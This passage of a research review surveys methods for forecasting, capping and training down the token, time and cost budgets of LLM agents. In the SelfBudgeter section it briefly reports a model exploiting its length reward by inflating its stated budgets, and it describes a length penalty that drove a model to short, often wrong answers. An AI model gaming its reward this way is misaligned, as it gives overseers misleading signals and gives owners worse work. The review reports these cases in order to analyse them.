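| SWE-bench | Fix real software problems | Tokens, set separately for each model | 33–72% | 7–44% |
| Warehouse | Manage stock and cash to reach a target | Dollars, weeks and shelf space | – | 17–50% |

The warehouse has no natural pass mark because more cash is always better. Lin and colleagues therefore added a cash target and three budgets to each recorded run, chosen so that half of the runs met every condition.

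### Optimism and late alarms

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, predicted intervals that missed the true value were more often too low than too high. Within an environment, the weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Estimates changed as the work went on but did not always improve. Gemini became much better at judging whether it could finish Sokoban puzzles, while Qwen became worse on SWE-bench.

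The models were especially slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Lin and colleagues conclude that being good at a task has little to do with predicting the resources it will use, citing a correlation of about 0.35. They are inconsistent about which measures this correlation relates. In the introduction, it is between task success and hit rate; in a later passage, between task success and judging whether a run can finish; and in a third, between hit rate and that same judgment. The third description fits their published results best, since hit rate and that judgment correlate at 0.33 across the 20 combinations. Task success correlates with either of them at about 0.45 across the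 15 combinations that have a success rate, but with so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8.

The model rankings are better evidence that solving tasks and estimating their resource use are different abilities. On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most problems, but GPT-5.2's estimates had a higher hit rate, 44% compared with 30% for Opus. On Search-R1, Opus succeeded most often, but Sonnet estimated better. Opus ranked first in both abilities on Sokoban.

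### Newer models and running time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer models and found errors in the opposite direction. They asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then timed separate runs with no limit.

| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
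| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |

Language models are therefore not always as optimistic as they were in the earlier tests. But these forecasts were of running time, and a model can overestimate that while underestimating how many tokens it will use. The models also worked at their highest reasoning setting, unlike those in *BAGEN*.

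Forecasting a task and keeping to a limit turned out to be different skills. When its instructions set a working time, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, even though its own forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of nearly three.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long a finished run had taken. With the full record available, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, the factor rose to 5.4. The agents apparently work out elapsed time from what they can read, which is a reason for the harness to display what they have used and what remains.

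### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

Even a late prediction of failure can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the harness ended each run at the first answer of "impossible", it would save between 28% (with Opus) and 64% (with GPT-5.2) of the tokens used on failed runs, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied widely between environments.

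| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong answers of "impossible" on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | None |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

The warehouse runs produced the largest savings and 97% of the false alarms. Those that failed did so only against targets the researchers added afterwards, so the SWE-bench figures are a better guide for owners of coding agents. The savings also exclude the tokens used to ask the question at every turn.

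The cost of those tokens can determine whether stopping early saves money. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 succeed, so each success costs $1.67. A monitor that halves the spending on the 40 failures but wrongly stops two runs that would have succeeded lowers this to $80/58, or $1.38. If the monitor itself costs 30 cents a run, the cost per success rises to $110/58, or $1.90, which is more than the $1.67 without a monitor.

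*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when leading models served as monitors. When Claude Opus 5 watched runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was the best monitor at telling failing runs from successful ones, but it raised the cost per solved problem by 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled that cost when it watched runs by the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

Their alternative uses five small models trained on recorded runs labelled with their outcomes. At the fifth tool call and every third call after it, each model reads the latest three steps and estimates the probability that the run will fail. The harness stops the run if the average estimate passes a threshold. Liang and colleagues set this threshold so that it would have stopped no more than about 5% of the successful runs in a separate sample. Each check costs about 0.025 cents. They tested the monitor on SWE-bench Verified,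 the 500 problems that Bai and colleagues used, and on part of the costlier SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent and benchmark | Change in cost per solved problem | Successful runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | −4.5% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | +0.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | −24.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | −30.6% | 91.6% |

On the Verified problems, the monitor did little harm because it rarely acted. It stopped 5% of Luna's failures and none of Sonnet's. On the Pro problems it saved much more, but it also stopped 40 of the 144 Luna runs that would have succeeded, or about 28%, when the target was 5%. Cost per solved problem is misleading here because it ignores what a solution is worth. If each of those 40 solutions was worth $100 to the owner, losing them would far outweigh a few dollars of saved computing.

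The metareasoning rule for retries also suits this decision better than stopping whenever failure is likely. If finishing would cost another $2 and a solution is worth $50, the agent should stop only if its chance of success falls below 4%. Applying the rule requires an estimate of that chance, which an agent that answers only "possible" or "impossible" does not provide.

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, may give earlier warning of failure. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small models as they played a crafting game and shopped on a simulated website. From the first round, the classifiers predicted failure about as well as a monitor of outward behaviour did at its best, two or three rounds later. Stopping the runs they predicted would fail saved 25% to 60% of tokens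 while keeping about 90% of successes. The models had at most seven billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for larger or newer ones. Owners who rent a closed model can't use this method because they can't read its activations.

Ruan and colleagues also calculate how much testing is needed before promising that a monitor will stop few runs that would have succeeded. If the monitor stops none of *n* successful test runs, its owner can claim with 95% confidence that it lets at least 0.05^(1/*n*) of successful runs finish. Promising 99% therefore takes at least 299 successful runs that the monitor has never seen, which is a lot for an owner with a few long and expensive tasks.

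### Training a model to estimate

Developers can also train a model to give better estimates, which is different from training it to use fewer resources. Lin and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on an easier, one-box version of Sokoban. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with correct answers, then reinforcement learning that rewarded narrow intervals containing the true cost.

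Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were impossible, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The untrained model did worse than that because it almost never answered "impossible" correctly. Lin and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the form of the answer. That is plausible, but it may also have learned to recognize impossible puzzles from the 794 examples.

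Intervals improved less. The share that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages, and the interval's midpoint was typically off by 28%. The reward favoured narrow intervals, so it offered little incentive to raise the share much above half. Fine-tuning on very wide intervals brought the share above 90%, with a typical error of about 170%, although Lin and colleagues describe 47% as a ceiling.

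Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed in all three attempts. In two, the model answered "impossible" every time, which earned a small reward on half of the cases. In the third, it gave single numbers instead of intervals.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. After training on Search-R1, 57% of intervals contained the true cost, with a typical error of 9%. The share was 79% for warehouse costs and zero on SWE-bench. It was also zero for two other small models trained on Sokoban. When Lin and colleagues moved a trained estimator to a different task, its reward fell to between 17% and 36% of its reward on the original task. In two of the three transfers, no interval contained the true cost, so the remaining reward came from recognising impossible cases.

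### Forecasting from past runs

The forecaster can also be a statistical model that needs much less computation than a language model. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) used decision trees trained on records of earlier runs. They collected 11,712 runs by six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Their method accounts for rereading explicitly. It splits a run into an earlier part, which adds *g* tokens to the history, and a later part, which makes *n* model calls. Rereading those tokens adds *n* × *g* tokens to the later part. For example, if a test log adds 5,000 tokens and 40 calls remain, the forecast rises by 200,000 tokens.

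Before a run started, this forecaster was on average 2% worse than the best of four other methods, one of which was asking the agent. During the run, its error was 28% lower than that of the best other method. The agents' own estimates were also overconfident. Their ranges were supposed to contain the true cost 90% of the time, but did so only 53% of the time at the start and 77% during the run. The forecaster's ranges contained it 82% and 91% of the time, partly because they were much wider.

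Ouyang and colleagues then replayed 288 GPT-5.4 runs with a rule that used the forecasts to decide when to stop. The rule used 21% fewer tokens than fixed budgets and let the same number of runs finish. They did not check whether those runs had solved their problems, so the rule might have changed how many were solved.

The forecaster needs examples of similar tasks to predict well. On a new type of task, its error was 31% higher than the agent's for the next call and 47% higher for the rest of the run. After it learned from 20 tasks of that type, its error was 18% lower than the agent's for the next call and 15% lower for the rest of the run. An owner who keeps records of what past runs used could therefore soon have better forecasts than the agent's, with almost no extra computing per run.

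## Budgets supplied from outside the model

Most owners cannot retrain a model, but they can change what it reads and what the surrounding software allows. The least strict methods only tell the agent about its budget. Stricter methods let a separate program choose the agent's next step, and the strictest methods stop the run.

### Telling the agent what remains

An agent has no running count of its resource use unless the harness displays one. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added one, called Budget Tracker, to agents that search the web. After each tool result, the tracker lists how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The standing instructions also recommend how to work at each stage.

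| Budget left | Searches at a time | Pages to open | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5, varied | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3, precise | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10% | One search or page in total, only if essential | – | Answer, or admit there is no answer |

Liu and colleagues tested the tracker on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

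| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

On its own, raising the limit from 30 to 100 barely changed the number of searches, because the agent usually stopped once it had a plausible answer or got stuck. It reached 50 searches on fewer than 1% of questions. With the tracker and a limit of 100, accuracy rose to 14.6%.

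With a limit of 10, an agent using the tracker matched the ordinary agent's accuracy at a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. But it cost about 30% more than the ordinary agent at the same limit of 10. The tracker therefore helps an agent use its budget more effectively but doesn't necessarily reduce its spending.

The largest gain came in programming. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 commands, the tracker raised the share that Gemini 3 Flash solved from 36.8% to 55.4% at almost the same cost. Without the tracker, the agent averaged 46 commands, so many of its runs must have ended at the limit. The tracker probably helped mainly by prompting the agent to submit a fix in time. With a limit of 70, the gain shrank to seven percentage points, and each solved problem cost 33 cents with the tracker and 34 cents without it.

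In all these tests the harness ended a run at the limit, so the tests don't show whether the agents would have stopped by themselves. Lamb and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budgets without enforcing a cap, and the models kept to them poorly until they were trained further.

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller method, BATS, in which the agent plans and checks its work against the budget. The agent sorts the clues in a question into broad ones that can produce candidate answers and narrow ones that can confirm them. It then keeps a checklist that records what each step used. When the agent proposes an answer, a second prompt has the model check every condition in the question. The model then accepts the answer, continues, or abandons that search and starts again from a summary, depending on the result and the remaining budget.

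BATS correctly answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, about twice the ordinary agent's share, but it cost about $1.10 per question instead of 10 cents. It keeps making new attempts until an allowance runs out. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, its accuracy fell to 18.7%. Repeated runs that vote on the answer are a fairer comparison. On a set of Chinese questions, BATS with early stopping reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents a question, while voting cost more than 50 cents a question to reach the same accuracy.

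### Choosing each step by the budget left

A budget display still relies on the model to change course. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to decide which line of work the agent continues. The agent's partial attempts form a tree, and each node records one line of search so far. The budget limits tool calls and output tokens.

1. The model outlines a plan and estimates how many tool calls it needs. The question becomes the first node, with a low value.
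2. The program picks a node at random, favouring nodes with high values.
3. The model takes one step from that node, such as a search, which creates a new node.
4. The same model, now prompted as a critic, estimates how much the step helped. The new node's value is the old value plus this change.
5. If the value passes a threshold, the model writes an answer. If the step helped but not enough, the program instructs the model to go deeper. If it didn't help, the program asks for a different approach.
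6. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and the program returns the answer with the highest value.

The critic scores the change because models tend to overrate their work when they score it as a whole.

The remaining budget affects the second step. The program picks a node of value *V* with probability proportional to *V*^(1/*r*), where *r* is the fraction left of whichever resource is closer to running out. If two nodes are worth 0.8 and 0.4, the program picks the better one 67% of the time with the full budget left, 80% with half left, 94% with a quarter left, and 99.9% with a tenth left. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as resources run down.

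Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions that each require several searches. With the method and five tool calls, the small model GPT-OSS-20B gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time. When it instead made independent attempts and took a vote, it was right 19.4% of the time with five calls and 33.4% with twenty. The five-call comparison favors the tree-based method, because few complete attempts fit into five calls, which leaves little to vote on. A more informative test used ten calls and added the method's parts one at a time.

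| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts and a vote | 26.8% |
| Tree, with nodes picked at random | 21.5% |
| Tree, with nodes picked by value | 30.9% |
| Tree, with nodes picked by value and remaining budget | 38.8% |

The tree alone made results worse because it spread a small budget over too many lines of search. Taking the remaining budget into account added almost eight points. But the token budget covers only output, not everything the critic reads at each step, which the owner also pays for.

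Li and colleagues prove that the method will very probably reach an answer if the budget is large enough. The proof doesn't show that the answer is right, and the required budget is very large. For example, guaranteeing a 95% chance of reaching an answer four good steps away takes about 15 million steps if there are at most ten nodes to choose from, values are between 0.1 and 1, and the exponent is at most 5.

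*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a score for each possible action: searching, splitting up the question, or answering. The score is the expected progress, minus a penalty that grows as the budget shrinks, divided by the share of the budget the action would use. The value of a computation is instead calculated by subtracting its resource use. Dividing by resource use makes sense when the budget is fixed and the aim is to get as much as possible out of it.

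With the model Qwen3-32B, this score beat the tree search in 15 of 16 combinations of question set and budget, and BATS in 10. Removing the budget penalty lowered the average answer score, which gives partial credit, from 0.52 to 0.38 at one budget level. The advantage was less consistent with a larger model, and a bigger budget sometimes led to worse answers. The budgets were only one to three tool calls and 100 to 500 output tokens, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

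### Giving the agent estimates of its uncertainty

To decide whether to search, an agent needs to know how much of its budget the search would use, and it needs an estimate of whether the search would change its answer. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) puts such estimates in the prompt.

The researchers began with a game in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can pick a box or first check one, but each check reduces the prize to a fixed fraction of its current value. The best strategy is to pick the likeliest box if its probability is higher than that fraction, and otherwise to check it. Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If a check leaves 80% of the prize, picking at once is worth 0.60 of the original prize on average and checking first is worth 0.74. If a check leaves half, checking first is worth 0.45, so the agent should pick at once.

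Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probabilities and the model could reason before acting. It did so in 20% of games without reasoning, and in 23% with reasoning but no probabilities, although nobody could play well without knowing them. Even a small model can evidently work out the best strategy from given probabilities, so the harder problem is finding the right numbers for a real task.

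For factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and adjusted the stated confidence using its record on earlier questions. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. The agent then chose between answering directly and looking the answer up. If it is right 58% of the time after a lookup, and a lookup halves the reward, it should answer directly whenever its confidence is above 29%.

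The average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293 on these questions and from 0.229 to 0.240 on a task of reading data files of unknown format. The agent's behaviour changed more. Without estimates, it always tested the file's format before running its code, whatever each action cost, but with them it sometimes skipped the tests when running the code had a low cost. Like cost forecasts, the method needs records of similar tasks.

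### Effort settings

Some models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. For example, Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash by setting its "thinking budget" to 0, and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of 1,024 tokens. Other settings offer levels such as low and medium. These settings apply to each model call, so an agent with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens could still use about 100,000 reasoning tokens over 100 turns.

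In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) tested models from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family at three levels of effort on 50 logic puzzles. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming they counted timed-out runs as failures.

| Reasoning effort | Time limit | Average reasoning tokens | Solved | Timed out | Solved, among runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 seconds | 0 | 70% | 26% | 95% |
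| Low | 60 seconds | 718 | 76% | 14% | 88% |
| Medium | 90 seconds | 1,519 | 86% | 10% | 96% |

Ye and Tan conclude that the effort setting lets users trade tokens for accuracy, but they raised the time limit along with the effort. Among runs that finished in time, medium effort did no better than none, so most of the improvement may have come from the extra time. An owner comparing settings could separate the two effects by changing one limit at a time.

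### Limits for a whole team of agents

*Agent Contracts* mainly proposes giving each job a written specification that lists the permitted tools, a limit on every resource, a time limit and the conditions for success. Software outside the agent checks these terms after each action and ends the job when any limit is reached. Ye and Tan compared eight popular agent frameworks and found that all offer timeouts, a maximum number of iterations and at least partial token limits, but none has a rule for dividing a budget among several agents.

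Under their rule, the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents must add up to no more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 in reserve and give three workers 30,000 each. If a worker starts further agents, their budgets come out of its 30,000, and any tokens it doesn't use go back into a shared pool. A separate cap on each agent gives much weaker protection. If one request multiplies into 364 agents, as in the earlier example, a cap of 30,000 tokens each still allows 10.9 million in total.

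Ye and Tan tested limits on a pair of agents that wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. One version was limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and had a display of what remained. The other had no token limit, no display and up to six rounds. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the number of solved problems fell from 42 to 37. Ye and Tan note that the drop in solved problems is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

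The limited runs averaged far less than 50,000 tokens, so the token cap can rarely have mattered. The savings presumably came from the display and the smaller number of rounds. Without limits, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few very long runs accounted for much of the total, and caps are most useful against such runs.

In another test, with a team of three research agents, one agent had a limit of 40,000 tokens, but the software stopped it only after it had used 56,000. Ye and Tan explain that software can measure a call's token use only after the call has finished. A check between calls can therefore prevent the next call but not shorten the current one.

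### Reserving the cost before a call

A system can prevent such overruns by reserving the most a call could use before the call starts. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) routes every model and tool call through a gateway, a program that keeps a ledger the agent cannot change. Before a model call, the gateway counts the tokens in the request, adds the maximum length of the reply and reserves the total. It refuses the call if the account holds too little. After the call, it deducts the actual amount used and releases the rest.

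Suppose the account holds 20,000 tokens and replies can be up to 4,000 tokens long. For a request of 12,000 tokens, the gateway reserves 16,000. If the reply takes 1,000, the gateway deducts 13,000 and leaves 7,000. The next request has grown to 13,000 tokens and would need 17,000, so the gateway refuses it. A meter that only checks for a positive balance would allow the request, which could exceed the balance by 10,000 tokens.

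Reservation matters even more when calls run in parallel. If an agent sends five of the first requests at once, all five pass a simple balance check, but only one can reserve its tokens. But reserving tokens means the agent rarely uses its full budget, because an account that still holds thousands of tokens can be too low for another call.

The ledger also has to show spending sooner than the owner's bill does. The accounting agent ran up $50,000 in under an hour, so even an hourly report would have come too late. Ye and Tan mention a team that learned from a $47,000 invoice that two of its agents had been asking each other for clarification for eleven days.

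A tool call may use no tokens directly, so Chen and colleagues set separate limits on the number of calls, their duration and the size of their results. These limits don't cover a script that keeps running in the background without making further calls through the gateway. To limit such scripts too, an owner can run the agent in a container with limits on processor time, memory and disk space for everything inside it, and delete the container at a fixed time. Rented machines elsewhere need their own spending limit and end date.

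A cap is also useless if the agent can renew it. *Bounded Autonomy* gives each subtask its budget once, based on what similar work used in normal runs. The agent gets no new tokens by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask. A fixed part of the total budget is reserved for recovery and shared by all interrupted subtasks.

Outsiders can deliberately inflate an agent's costs, yet an audit in *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 95 public code repositories for connecting agents to tools limited cost.

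Chen and colleagues tested their system on simulated customer-service tasks. On ordinary tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, agents succeeded 76% of the time with or without the system and used almost the same number of tokens. When a tool returned 512 kilobytes of repetitive text, the system cut token use by 77%, and the success rate was three percentage points lower. But when irrelevant text built up over several tool results, the system cut token use by 23% in the most severe condition, and success fell from 57% to 43%.

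The method requires someone to divide each type of task into subtasks in advance, and software must be able to verify that each one is complete. It suits refunds and flight changes better than research or programming, where the agent often discovers the necessary steps as it works.

### What a cap leaves unfinished

In the three kinds of disruption that Chen and colleagues tested, agents completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with the recovery fund, compared with between 21% and 31% without it. Stopping a run protects the budget, but the owner may have paid for most of a task and received nothing usable.

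A cap takes effect at a set count, however important the remaining work is. If an agent has five bugs to fix and the budget is enough for three, the last two go unfixed, even if one of them is the most serious. The owner or the agent has to put the important work first.

Software can at least warn the agent before its budget runs out. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, the harness reports the remaining budget each time the agent uses another tenth, and tells the agent to finish when nine tenths are gone. If the agent is still working on a text problem when the budget runs out, the harness submits the latest output, which may be worse than an earlier one. In the tree search of Li and colleagues, if the tool calls run out or the tokens run low before there is an answer, the program makes the model answer from the most promising node. This is better than submitting the latest output if the critic's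 values are reliable. For programming, a harness could save a copy of the files whenever the tests pass and restore the last saved copy when it stops the run.

A warning at a fixed fraction of the budget can still come too late. Suppose the budget is 200,000 tokens, counting everything the model reads on each call, and the conversation has grown to 30,000 tokens. A warning when a tenth of the budget remains would leave 20,000 tokens, too few for even one more call. The harness should therefore estimate how many tokens the agent needs to finish, add a margin for error, and give the warning while at least that many remain.

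## Training a model to ration its reasoning in one answer

Displays, effort settings and caps leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to reason less, and most have tried this on single answers. The model reads a question, writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) and answers, all without tools. The only resource to limit is then the tokens it writes, and a program can usually check the answer.

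### A price on every token

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. If the question is *x* and the correct answer is *y*, a chain of thought *z* earns

reward = ln *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − ln *P*(*y* | *x*) − *γ* × (number of tokens in *z*)

*P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers correctly without reasoning, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that it answers correctly after the reasoning chain *z*. The penalty per token is *γ*.

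Suppose reasoning raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The gain is ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the net reward is about 0.19 for a chain of 500 tokens and about −0.21 for a chain of 900. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the gain from 0.4 cannot exceed 0.92, and any chain longer than 916 tokens has a negative net reward. If the model starts at 0.01, the limit is about 4,600 tokens. A single penalty rate can therefore allow more reasoning on harder questions.

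Because of the logarithm, the reward is too high for reasoning on nearly hopeless questions. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 also earns 0.69, although it produces only one more correct answer per thousand questions, compared with 400 more in the example.

### The training loop and its results

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes four chains of thought for each question.
2. A program calculates the reward for each chain and subtracts the average for that question.
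3. The program discards every chain that scored below average. It can also discard chains that led to a wrong answer.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the remaining chains, and the resulting model writes the chains for the next round.

Say the four chains in the example have 300, 500, 700 and 900 tokens. The shortest raises the probability only to 0.5, and the others raise it to 0.8. Their rewards are −0.08, 0.19, −0.01 and −0.21, which average −0.02. Training keeps any chain that beats the average, so it keeps the chains of 500 and 700 tokens, even though the longer one's length penalty slightly exceeds its gain.

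De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds on up to 4,096 questions, with a penalty of 0.1 per token, a hundred times the penalty in the example. At that rate, the penalty for ten extra tokens outweighs a 2.7-fold increase in the answer's probability. Training must therefore have mostly kept the shortest of the chains that reached the right answer.

The table compares the results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, with those of STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning chain that leads to a correct answer, regardless of length. The accuracies are rescaled, presumably to remove the effect of guessing, and the maths figures are calculated from the published averages.

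| Questions | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, with a price | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, with a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 121 | 77 | 66.6% | 71.2% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 130 | 91 | 52.5% | 55.8% |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 260 | 184 | about 27% | about 32% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 380 | 330 | 43.6% | 41.3% |
| Average | 223 | 171 | 47.4% | 50.1% |

A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, used 32% fewer tokens than with STaR, and its average accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the shorter chains did not reduce accuracy.

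It is less clear that the models learned when reasoning is worthwhile. The smaller model wrote half as many tokens on easy questions, which it could answer without reasoning, as on hard ones when trained with a token penalty, and a third fewer when trained with STaR. But the penalty removed a similar number of tokens from both groups, 56 from the easy questions and 50 from the hard ones. The larger model's reasoning chains were 36% shorter for easy questions than for hard ones under either method.

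De Sabbata and colleagues did not test agents, but they note that an agent's reward would also have to account for the resources its tool calls use.

### When the price is too high

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an example of a badly chosen length penalty. The model, the very small Llama-3.2-1B, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, its answers to GSM8K problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

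The training worked as designed, raising the average reward (accuracy minus the token penalty) from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.15 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.21. At a penalty of 0.005 per token, 200 tokens cancel out the reward for a correct answer, so the model earned more reward by answering briefly, even though its answers were often wrong. Accuracy fell proportionally more on harder problems. It fell from 15.3% to 8.1% on a version of GSM8K with more difficult numbers, compared with 97.8% to 83.9% on simple arithmetic problems.

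Any fixed penalty per token tends to affect hard problems most. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, then 2,000 tokens of reasoning are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points, and 8,000 tokens only if they raise it by more than 80. Giving up on the problem that needs 8,000 tokens may be the right choice if both answers are worth the same to the owner. But an answer to a hard problem is often worth more, and a reward of 1 for every correct answer doesn't reflect this.

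### A target length in the prompt

A model trained with one price has one habitual level of effort. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length of each answer. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to every training question, with targets between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − actual length|

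Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction subtracts 0.3 from the reward. This version, L1-Exact, has to use up its target even on easy questions. In a second version, L1-Max, the target is a maximum. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it ends exactly at the limit, more if it ends sooner and less if it overruns, while a wrong answer earns nothing.

On maths problems, the average length was within about 3% of the target, but answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. The typical error for a single answer (the root mean square) was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. Control was weaker in other subjects. The average length missed the target by 21% on reasoning tests and 41% on general knowledge.

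Training worked much better than forcing the model to stop. With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the same base model with its length controlled by software, which often cut it off mid-reasoning. At least one company has also used the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both L1 rewards, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

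### Reminders of what remains

L1 states the target once, before the model starts writing. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds reminders during writing. Its software inserts one of eight special tokens as the model works through each eighth of its budget. These tokens resemble the display of remaining searches that helped web-research agents, but the developers also train the model to respond to them.

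The model first learns from examples that contain the special tokens, then goes through reinforcement learning with budgets that shrink from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. The reward is 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format, and up to 0.15 for the answer's length. The length reward drops much faster when an answer is over budget than when it is under. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 loses a quarter of the length reward, and an answer of 2,500 loses all of it.

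Wen and colleagues measured the share of a small model's answers that finished within 2,000 tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It rose from 47% after the first stage of reinforcement learning to 87% after the stage with the smallest budget. A last stage with mixed budgets improved accuracy at the larger limits but lowered the share to 80%, so one answer in five still needed a hard cap to stay within 2,000 tokens.

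The trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and another maths set was on average 4.2 percentage points higher than the original model's at the same budgets. It showed no clear gain on the harder problems of AIME, an American school competition. With 6,000 tokens, for example, the trained model scored 25.6% and the original 25.7%.

The length reward is highest when an answer uses exactly its budget. This suits an owner who pays for every token less well than one who has a deadline and gains nothing by finishing early.

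### Letting the model set its own budget

Both methods need someone to choose a number. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to begin each answer by stating how many tokens it will need. The user can then decide whether to wait, or enter a smaller number.

A correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, depending on how closely its length matches the budget the model stated. The model loses 0.4 if that budget is larger than the original model needed to answer the same question correctly. This penalty does not apply if the original model got the question wrong, so it does not discourage long reasoning on problems the model has yet to solve. A correct answer always earns at least 0.1, more than any wrong one.

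Li and colleagues found that the model learned to exploit the length reward by inflating its stated budgets. The reward accepts answers within a set tolerance of the stated budget, and a correct answer earns most at the lower edge of that range. With a tolerance of 50%, a 1,000-token answer scores best if the model has stated a budget of 2,000. A fixed tolerance of 20% instead caused answers to AIME problems to shrink to about 1,500 tokens, and accuracy fell to 10%. The final version starts with a very loose tolerance and tightens it steadily during training.

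| Problems | Original model | Trained for correctness and format only | SelfBudgeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.1%, 2,865 tokens | 84.6%, 1,258 tokens | 84.1%, 1,232 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 74.9%, 5,327 tokens | 76.3%, 3,123 tokens | 78.5%, 2,327 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 22.2%, 14,444 tokens | 20.0%, 11,095 tokens | 21.1%, 4,288 tokens |

SelfBudgeter's answers were 61% shorter on average than the original model's. The middle column shows that the budget rewards account for only part of the reduction. On the easiest problems, ordinary training produced the same improvement. On AIME, the budget rewards cut the length by another 61%, and accuracy differed by only one or two answers out of 90.

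### A price that training finds

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set an average budget for all answers and let training find the price that achieves it. If *L* is the length of an answer and *B* is the budget, the reward is

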